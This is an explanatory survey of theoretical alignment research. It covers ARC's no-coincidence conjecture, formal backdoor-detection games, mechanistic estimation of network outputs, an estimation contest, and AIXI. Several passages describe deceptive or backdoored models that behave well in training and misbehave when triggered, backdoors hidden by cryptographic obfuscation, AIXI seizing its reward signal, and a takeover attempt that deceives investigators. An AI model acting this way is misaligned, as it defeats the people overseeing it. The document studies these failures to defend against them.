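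V has to accept some circuits without P. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no discernible pattern. For each setting of the first n bits, the same 2^n settings of the other bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that does too. The probability that none does is about 1/e, so about 37% of these circuits have P, and apart from the untouched bits they may have it by luck. Since V must accept every circuit with P, the untouched bits have to be enough of a reason to accept, and V will then also accept circuits of this kind that lack P.

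### Making the verifier more reliable

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona investigated how far the 99% could rise. The method starts with a verifier V that wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits without P. Recognising a wrongly accepted circuit is a problem in NP, because two short strings confirm it: the advice that V accepts, and an input that shows the circuit lacks P. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so some polynomial-time translation f turns wrongly accepted circuits into circuits without P and all other circuits into circuits with P.

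The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice. If C has P, it passes both tests. If C lacks P but V wrongly accepts it, f(C) also lacks P, and V might reject f(C).

V rejects 99% of random circuits without P, but the circuits that f produces are not random, and V could be wrong about all of them. De Bona therefore assumes that there is always some translation for which V catches at least a fixed share δ of the mistakes, and calls this assumption Reduction-Regularity. After m rounds, the share of mistakes is at most 0.01·(1 − δ)^m. If δ is 10%, 44 rounds reduce this bound from 1% to 0.01%. De Bona considers the assumption reasonable, but an ARC researcher replied that there was no obvious reason for it to be true.

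The extra rounds may greatly increase V's running time. If the translation turns a circuit of size s into one of size s², each round can double the exponent. After 44 rounds, a running time of s could become s^(2^44). This is still polynomial for any fixed error rate, but no computer could finish that many steps, even for a circuit with two gates.

Neyman pointed out that an exponentially small error rate can be low enough to leave no mistakes at all, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. If the extra rounds made V's running time grow only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate, V could reach that rate in polynomial time, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman thought it unlikely that anyone could show this easily, and had suggested that the running time might be exponential in 1/ε.

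### Doubts about the conjecture

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to Neyman, and De Bona is inclined to agree. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* predicts that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will be false or unprovable, because of cryptography or because some true statements have no proof. For instance, a circuit might have a surprising property for a reason that nobody could check, or even guess, without a secret key. This seems less damaging to ARC's version, since the advice string could contain the key, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who has to find the advice.

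Other readers argued that many mathematical facts, such as the exact number of steps a simple program runs before stopping, are true for no reason. ARC's researchers replied that the principle does not cover ordinary luck. If someone can describe about a thousand possibilities, each with a 1% chance, about ten should happen by luck and need no explanation. For large n, P is so improbable that no circuit should have it by luck. In ARC's experiments, small circuits with P had obvious structure that explained it, but Neyman acknowledges that large ones may not.

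The conjecture appears to have no published proof or refutation. When Neyman published *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. A refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, so it is probably very hard to find. A proof may not exist even if the conjecture is true, because it would have to rule out that some circuit has the property P purely by luck. Neyman suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle this, but thinks that finding a particular verifier that probably works is realistic.

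A counterexample would also be hard to produce. Anyone who proved that a family of circuits had P could give V that proof as advice for each circuit, so the family would not be a counterexample. Replying to a reader who made this argument, Neyman noted that a refutation would have to show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying which one.

### A game that only an unlimited defender can win

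In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a related problem, defending against backdoors. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that a time limit can reduce the defender from near-certain success to guessing. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger, and almost nowhere else. ARC uses backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training but misbehaves when it detects that training is over. They model the problem as a game in which all functions map n bits to a 0 or a 1 and belong to some class F.

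1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, and has to say which.

The defender gets the function's full description and as many random examples of its behaviour as it has time to use, and the attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could pick two functions that disagree on one input and call either of them the original, and the defender could do no better than guessing.

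How well an unlimited defender does depends on the VC dimension of F, written d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ leaves out a constant factor. The defender learns a new function from a batch of examples, uses it to predict the output on the given input, and repeats this with fresh batches. If most predictions disagree with the function it received, it reports a backdoor. Each batch has about 1/(5ε) examples, few enough that most batches contain no input on which f and f* disagree. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10^(−6), a batch has 200,000 examples, and with enough batches the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

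The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the functions in F from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead and win efficiently, provided ε is small enough. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that, given two circuits with the same behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was rewritten. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to construct such obfuscation under well-studied assumptions.

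An unlimited defender would almost always win the same game. If the attacker's circuits have million-bit descriptions, d is at most a million. If all 100-bit inputs are equally likely and the functions disagree on only one of them, d·ε is about 10^(−24). The functions contain enough information to find the backdoor, but under these assumptions an efficient defender cannot extract it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites the result but distinguishes such backdoors from those an attacker introduces through training data.

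For some classes, such as decision trees, the defender needs hardly any time. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε = 2^(−60). If the trigger's path has length a in the original tree and b in the changed one, the trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits read along both paths, which is at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 60, and one of the paths must have at least 30 steps. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following such a long path in the original tree. The defender can therefore run the tree once and report a backdoor if the path is long. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer instead of learning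 a replacement.

The hardness result is about the worst case, and Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precisely hidden. Trained networks are still hard to read in a looser sense, but developers can observe the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. The attacker's secret key would be a short advice string that lets the defender easily detect the backdoor. ARC hopes information from training can help in a similar way.

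By 2026 ARC had moved from a single time limit for checking an explanation to a family of estimators, each with its own compute budget. An ARC researcher described this family in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A network with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of about the same length, learned during training, which the estimators would use to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need about n more bits of advice. The explanation would leave out details with no structure, and an estimator with a larger budget would compute more of them.

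## Estimating a network's average output within the cost of sampling it

Developers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs and counting. In 2025 ARC made the amount of computation this takes the standard for its own estimators. According to its matching sampling principle, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of a network can estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling would with a similar amount of computation, without relying on samples. The principle limits the algorithm's running time and the length of the explanation relative to the model, and one version also limits the computation used to find the explanation.

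### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC wants to know how often a model would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a detector reads each of the model's outputs and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average over random inputs is the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could train the model to lower it. But they would have to estimate it first, and a million random inputs will probably not include a failure that happens once in a billion inputs. Such rare failures can become much more common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

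In ARC's example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find one case, or 32 years at a billion runs a second. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results. That takes 3 × 10^6 runs, or three milliseconds. The estimate is rough, because each condition holds only once in a million runs on average. Using 100 million runs per condition would reduce the typical error to about 17% and still take less than a second.

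This saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If one condition usually causes the other two, the true probability could be close to 10^(−6), a trillion times higher than the estimate. The explanation therefore has to be right about whether conditions are independent, and ARC expects real networks to have a far more complicated structure than three separate conditions.

### The principle clause by clause

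Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and parameters θ, and let x be a random string of input bits. In ARC's first draft, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − average of M_θ(x))² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ(x).
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. Averaging the network's output over 1/ε² random inputs takes one run per input, and the expected squared error is the output's variance divided by the number of runs. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the typical error is 0.005, and halving it takes four times as many runs. G must be at least as accurate as sampling and take at most a constant factor more time.

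ARC limits the length of the explanation π because it hopes to learn π alongside θ, so updating the explanation should take no longer than updating the network. ARC also argues, in the spirit of its no-coincidence conjecture, that an object with much more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

Ordinary sampling meets the first two conditions on average, without any explanation. Only the third condition therefore keeps the principle from being trivial, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator computes its answer from the network's structure, without relying on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

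Mike Winer of ARC illustrates this with prime factors. Suppose each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Someone factors 1,000 random numbers and gets 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that the scores average zero and are independent of one another. Under that presumption, the 1,000 results give no information about the other billion numbers, so its estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. It may choose at random which numbers to factor, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative. ARC claims that if the presumption is wrong, some explanation would correct it.

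It is not obvious that such a cautious estimator can match sampling's accuracy with the same compute. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, while a quick calculation from its gates gives 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. ARC argues that a gap too large to be chance must have a cause, which can be described in π. For example, two parts of the circuit might read the same bit. A calculation that treats "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 that both are true, but the correct probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both.

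The output might instead depend only on the first ten bits, with 49% of their 1,024 settings giving a 1 by chance. π then lists those ten bits, and G runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings. If G has time for only 512 of them, it assumes that half of the rest give a 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. When the remaining behaviour is effectively random, as it is here, a mechanistic estimator can't do much better than sampling, so ARC asks only that it match sampling.

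Matching sampling is a weak requirement for rare events. With a probability of 10^(−18) and ε = 0.01, the second condition allows an error of 10^(−11), ten million times the probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the principle does not guarantee this.

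### When the explanation contains the answer

ARC points out a more basic flaw in the first draft. The average output is a single number, so π can contain it and G can copy it. This meets the limits on time, error and length without explaining anything about the network.

To repair the draft, ARC gives the network a second input, a random context c, and fixes π before anyone draws c. For a network that plays chess, c could be the starting position and x the random choices made during the game. G now has to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over x for whatever c comes up:

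average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x).

If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages, one for each context, and no explanation of a practical length can list them. The repair works only if there are many more contexts than π has room to list. A ten-bit context would give only 1,024 averages, which would easily fit in the explanation of a million-parameter network.

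ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts. A context c could encode a program, which the network then runs on x. The explanation π is fixed before c is chosen, so it can't help G with the hardest program. A guarantee for every c would therefore require G to predict arbitrary programs with no explanation.

### The cost of finding and checking an explanation

The repaired principle only says that a good explanation exists, which is no use to a developer if finding it takes as much computation as brute force. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", that counts this cost. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, into parameters θ = T(s). An explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation π = E(s), and it must satisfy

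Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts. Because E has the seed, it can repeat the training run and build up the explanation as structure appears in the network. ARC wants to watch training because some structure is easy to record as it forms, but an efficient observer may be unable to recover it from the finished weights. The original version is the special case where T and E have unlimited time, so T can pick the worst parameters and E can pick the most helpful explanation.

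If finding π takes as long as finding θ, ARC counts this as an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. A training run of 10^25 operations would need another 10^25 for the explanation. This limit is much looser than the one in ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, which allowed only a small amount of extra computation. The formula is looser still, since an explaining algorithm that always took 50 times as long as training would satisfy it with a tax of 5,000%.

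G does not have to check that π is true, so a false explanation can make the estimate wrong, which cannot happen with a compact proof. ARC accepts this for the train-and-explain version because the error condition already guarantees that E's explanations lead to accurate estimates on average. Requiring checkable explanations would also rule out some true ones. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can detect this and record it in π, but there may be no short proof of it.

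ARC estimates that with checkable explanations G would need |θ| times as long, or O(|θ|·Time(M_θ)/ε²). Roughly, this is because a parameter string of |θ| bits allows 2^|θ| different networks, and the most extreme of them can have an average output about √|θ| times further from the expected value than chance usually produces. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so making up for this takes |θ| times as many runs. For a model with a trillion parameters, the factor is at least 10^12, which would turn a one-hour estimate into one that takes more than 100 million years. ARC does not expect that much computation to be feasible.

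### Random half-spaces

ARC's first test case was to estimate, given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the probability that another random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. This probability depends on the angles between the k directions. For two directions, it is 1/4 if they are at right angles and 1/3 if they are 60 degrees apart. The problem is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros.

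The algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. For each direction in turn, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 within 90 degrees of that direction and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree. After the last direction, it computes the polynomial's average exactly. The degree is the largest d for which n^d ≤ 1/ε², so it is 2 when n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001.

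The difficult part was finding the closest polynomial fast enough. In this example, sampling takes about n/ε² = 10^9 steps per direction, while ordinary regression would take about 1/ε⁴ = 10^12. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reduced the number of steps to about 1/ε² per direction, apart from a logarithmic factor, by writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to random logical formulas and to permanents of random matrices. ARC has no general solution when the directions come from an arbitrary normal distribution, or when a learning algorithm chooses them.

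### Wide networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did the same for whole networks. Their networks have L hidden layers of n neurons each, and every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The weights are random, but the algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate that network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

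The method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer by summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm

1. starts from the known cumulants of the input,
2. calculates how the first weight matrix changes them,
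3. approximates the effect of the ReLU with polynomials, which gives the cumulants of the first layer's outputs,
4. repeats this for each layer and returns the means at the end.

For example, a first-layer neuron's value before the ReLU is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which makes the neuron's mean output about 1/√π, or 0.56. The algorithm can calculate this without running the network. It only starts approximating in later layers, where the distributions are no longer exactly normal.

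Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that falls as 1/n^K as the network's width n grows. But there are about n^K cumulants of order K, which at width 256 is 17 million for K = 3 and 4 billion for K = 4. A compressed representation reduces this number by a factor of n. Using it, Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth the algorithm reaches a squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n/ε²), provided ε² is at most on the order of 1/n². Sampling takes O(n²/ε²), a factor of n more. Their proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions in place of the ReLU, and they expect it to extend to other activation functions.

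In experiments at width 256, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* used about 17 billion samples per network to approximate the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the compressed versions of the algorithm had errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. With eight layers, the compressed versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, which the paper attributes to code that has not been seriously optimised.

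The most important result for ARC's purpose is about rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold that returns 1 only if its input is above 3. They ran the algorithm with K = 3, which took about as much compute as 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times is worse than always answering zero once the probability of returning 1 drops below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million.

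The theorem requires the depth to stay fixed while the width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most about (L/n)^K, times a constant that depends on K. At width 256 and K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would make this bound 512 times larger. No one knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones as ε approaches zero.

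### A contest to handle depth

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better estimation algorithms for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants write a program that reads a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling.

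The contest limits computation much as the principle's first condition does. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons and allowed 2.72 × 10^11 operations for each. At two operations per weight, this is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. Phase 2 networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and a budget of 2^41 operations, which also allows about 65,000 runs. Under the scoring rule that AIcrowd first published, the score is the squared error times the share of the budget used, counted as at least one half, and the lowest score wins. Above that minimum, the number of samples doesn't affect the average score of plain sampling, because doubling the samples halves the average squared error and doubles the computation.

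In Phase 1, contestants could compute outside the official operation counter, but each second of this counted against them at an unfavourable rate. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* bans computing outside the counter, because the results mean little unless every contestant's computation is counted in the same way. Contestants may still submit tables prepared beforehand with any amount of computation. Those tables can't contain the answers, because the final ranking uses new networks.

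ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic. In the warm-up round, with eight layers, the leading entries did appear to build on ARC's third-order method. But with 32 layers, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that at this depth a cumulant method using only the first two orders had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain in accuracy from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory at depth 16. The highest-ranked contestants had published nothing, so the census doesn't cover their methods.

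Some of the better published methods combined sampling with calculations from the network's weights. One contestant sampled as usual, then corrected the final estimate using the difference between the sample's average at layer 6 and an average calculated from the weights. This reduced the error by a factor of about 2.4. The method isn't mechanistic in the Alignment Research Center's sense, and the center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour methods that do not rely heavily on samples.

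AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio of depth to width went from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. Phase 1 suggests that at a width of 256, the known method no longer beats sampling at a depth that is ordinary for modern networks. It doesn't refute the principle, since someone may still find a mechanistic method that works on deep networks.

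### Networks with trained weights

With random weights, an explanation has nothing to describe, so π is empty in all of these results. The principle's more ambitious claims are about trained networks. According to the Alignment Research Center, particular high-order cumulants can become important in those networks, and π would have to specify which ones the algorithm should track. The center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating π after each step of training to the inductive step.

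ARC first seriously attempted this for a network with one very wide hidden layer, with random weights in the first layer and weights trained by gradient descent in the second. Leaving out high-order cumulants doesn't work here, because training can produce weights that make them the largest cumulants. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial, with coefficients supplied by π. The coefficients fit in the permitted length as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, and ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. G then has to add up an infinite series built from these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G has enough time to do this by brute force. For more moderate widths, ARC had only a partial solution when it described the work in 2025.

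Another test is AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano (2026) wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that explaining them "would be a huge milestone for us". A commenter claimed in reply to have done so, including for a network with 432 parameters, whose accuracy they said they had calculated from its weights as 0.953019. They kept the code private but reported that this figure matched the sampled accuracy to the last digit. Sampling has random error, so an exact match suggests that both figures came from the same samples, in which case the calculation would not be mechanistic.

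### Whether explaining costs as much as training

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50". He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

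The evidence for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated patterns, so perhaps it can also find the explanations. This is suggestive, but mathematicians tend to work on patterns they have some hope of explaining, and the comparison doesn't show how the compute needed for discovery and for explanation grows. Even a small difference in growth would make the plan fail. If finding a behaviour takes C operations and explaining it takes C^1.1, the explanation needs over 300 times as much compute as training when C is 10^25. Christiano accepts that explanation must scale as well as training, and says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't.

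A reader asked what success would look like for a chess program. Christiano replied that an explanation should let people predict how often the program beats another from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If one of the programs is hand-written, people would have to write part of the explanation themselves, and he conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program. The explanation would never contain a statement like "the model is not trying to win", but if the model decided to play badly in certain positions, its estimated chance of winning there should fall. Likewise, a takeover attempt should raise the estimated chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong, unless the model could also deceive the investigators.

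According to Winer's account of the programme, ARC has no general way to recognise structure as training creates it, to write it down or to use it in an estimator. Winer knows of no non-trivial case that ARC fully understands. The best guess is that explanations are a form of compression, but the shortest description may take too long to use. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, but using this description would mean repeating the training. Winer suggests that the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

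Real inputs are another difficulty, because no one can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Winer would allow sampling here, reasoning that training may have optimised the model to fool people, while nothing has optimised the world's data that way. ARC also hasn't yet decided what behaviour its methods should reward. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined several obstacles in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, but Winer notes that much of what ARC now considers central came later. On the problem of structure, Winer wants small examples that ARC can solve completely, and would regard continued failure to find any as "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of knowing within six to twelve months.

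## Problems posed for unlimited computers: ideal agents and human preferences

Although unlimited computation makes some alignment problems trivial or meaningless, some researchers prefer to start by assuming it. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this method unbounded analysis, and it long guided work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that an unlimited computer can do anything a limited one can, so someone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computation also cannot say how to solve it with less, and probably does not yet understand it.

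### Poe, Shannon and the chess machine

The standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play the game. He reasoned that gears can carry out the steps in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent can reply in many ways.

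In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly if it had enough time. It follows every legal sequence of moves until it ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every sequence ends because the game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that the opponent wins. The program therefore has an answer to every reply the opponent could choose.

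No computer could finish this search, and another 47 years passed before the program Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue depended on further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line of play once it is clear that one player would avoid it. But pruning shortens the search of Shannon's tree of moves, a concept Poe didn't have. Yudkowsky's entry *unbounded analysis* suggests that Shannon's outline would have taught Poe more than Deep Blue's far more complicated code.

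### Problems that brute force does not solve

In a 2015 post for MIRI, Nate Soares used this argument to choose research problems. He distinguished problems that researchers can solve in principle but not in practice from problems that they could not solve even by brute force, and MIRI worked on the second kind. In his example, nobody knows how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to pursue the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible.

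An unlimited computer could use brute force to maximise a score given by an indestructible box. It could go through all programs up to some length, keep those that correctly predict the box's past behaviour, and choose the actions that they predict will score highest. It could do this without understanding how the programs work. But to maximise diamond, it would have to find what represents carbon atoms in each program, and keep finding it after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. More computing power would not solve this problem. If the box were destructible, the best plan would probably be to break it open and set the score to its maximum.

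Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add a reason specific to safety in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. To trust a powerful system in untested conditions, developers need to know exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why this system should solve it. Explaining why a system should work has to wait until such systems exist, but researchers can work on specifying the problem in advance.

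Yudkowsky acknowledges that the method can produce trivial solutions. For example, if the problem is how an AI could trust a more capable successor that it has designed, an AI with unlimited computation could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it does. But this requires the first AI to be larger than the second, which defeats the purpose. He recommends turning this objection into a new requirement, in this case that the first AI must approve its successor without predicting every action. This requirement excludes exact simulation, much as a resource bound would, although it doesn't mention time or memory.

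### AIXI

The best-known result of this approach is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter observes that unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He offers AIXI as a definition.

AIXI interacts with its environment in turns. In turn k it takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. It treats every program q that could be producing its percepts as a possible environment and gives it the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. If the agent's life ends at turn m, it chooses

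a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ,

where ξ is the total weight of the programs that would produce all the percepts e₁ to e_m in response to the actions a₁ to a_m. This resembles Shannon's search, with the environment in place of the opponent. AIXI takes the best option at each of its own turns and a weighted sum over what the environment might do.

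For example, suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit its experience so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, action B earns 10 if the longer one is correct, and each earns nothing otherwise. A scores 8 × 1 = 8 and B scores 1 × 10 = 10, so AIXI chooses B.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, even with unlimited time. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which by his measure is at least as intelligent as any agent limited to a program of l bits and t steps per turn. AIXItl takes on the order of t·2^l steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, the factor 2^l is about 10^301. Constants of this kind also make universal search impractical.

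AIXI helped alignment researchers because its definition is exact. When someone pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could dismiss the problem as a misunderstanding of the definition. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a reward-based measure of intelligence would favour agents that control their observations over agents that achieve what the reward was supposed to represent.

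AIXI's definition also assumes that the agent is outside the world and that nothing in the world can change how it computes, so AIXI cannot represent the possibility of an anvil falling on its computer. Its list of possible environments also cannot include one that contains AIXI, because every program on the list is easier to compute than AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if two AIXI agents meet, each agent's true environment is therefore missing from its list.

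Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine attempts to repair this. In the simplest, the agent predicts its own actions and percepts as one sequence. They prove that this can fail even when the environment only repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. A standard adjustment to the probabilities fixes the problem for deterministic environments. The failure also requires a worst-case sequence of actions, which the agent might never choose.

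Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI proposed in 2015. It gives both the agent and its possible environments access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that themselves use the device. The environments the agent considers can then include ones that contain another such agent. An algorithm can approximate reflective AIXI more closely the longer it runs, but the theory still sets no limit on computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this its main serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

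### How the choice of language can ruin AIXI

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which theorists describe as the choice of a universal Turing machine. In 2003 Hutter thought that AIXI depended only slightly on this choice. The choice matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, because translating a program from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant.

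Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent gets evidence when its predictions are wrong, but it gets none about actions it never tries. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, one can design a language that gives the highest weight to a "dogmatic" environment. While the agent follows the policy, its experience cannot distinguish this environment from a normal one, but once it does anything else, it receives zero reward forever.

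Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the dogmatic environment has 100 times the weight of all the normal possibilities together. Disobeying the policy then has an expected value of only 1/101, or about 0.0099, even if it would earn the maximum reward in a normal environment. So an agent that expects 0.02 from the policy will never try anything else. In a bit-guessing task, such a language can make AIXI follow a policy that guesses only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than chance.

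The constant is small. In this example, any program from the original language needs only seven extra bits in the new one. Researchers could require short translation programs from each language to some standard language and back, but then they would have to justify the choice of standard.

These results undermine most of the ways in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal.

| Notion of optimality | Result |
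|---|---|
| Pareto optimality: no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Every policy has this property |
| Maximal intelligence: the highest expected reward over all environments, weighted by simplicity | Depends on the language; an AIXI built with another language can score close to the minimum |
| Strong asymptotic optimality: eventually doing as well as possible in every computable environment | No policy achieves it |
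| Weak asymptotic optimality: the same, but only on average over time | AIXI does not achieve it, though an agent that explores more does |

Every policy is Pareto optimal because, for any rival policy, some environment rewards the original and punishes the rival at the first point where they differ. Leike and Hutter also doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap it cannot escape, where rewards are low but the best policy is easy to find.

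AIXI does keep one useful property: it learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes. Leike and Hutter still allow that it may serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of language. AIXI already has unlimited computation, so more would not help. It lacks experience, because an agent that values early rewards has to start using what it knows before it has explored enough.

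### Inferring what a person wants

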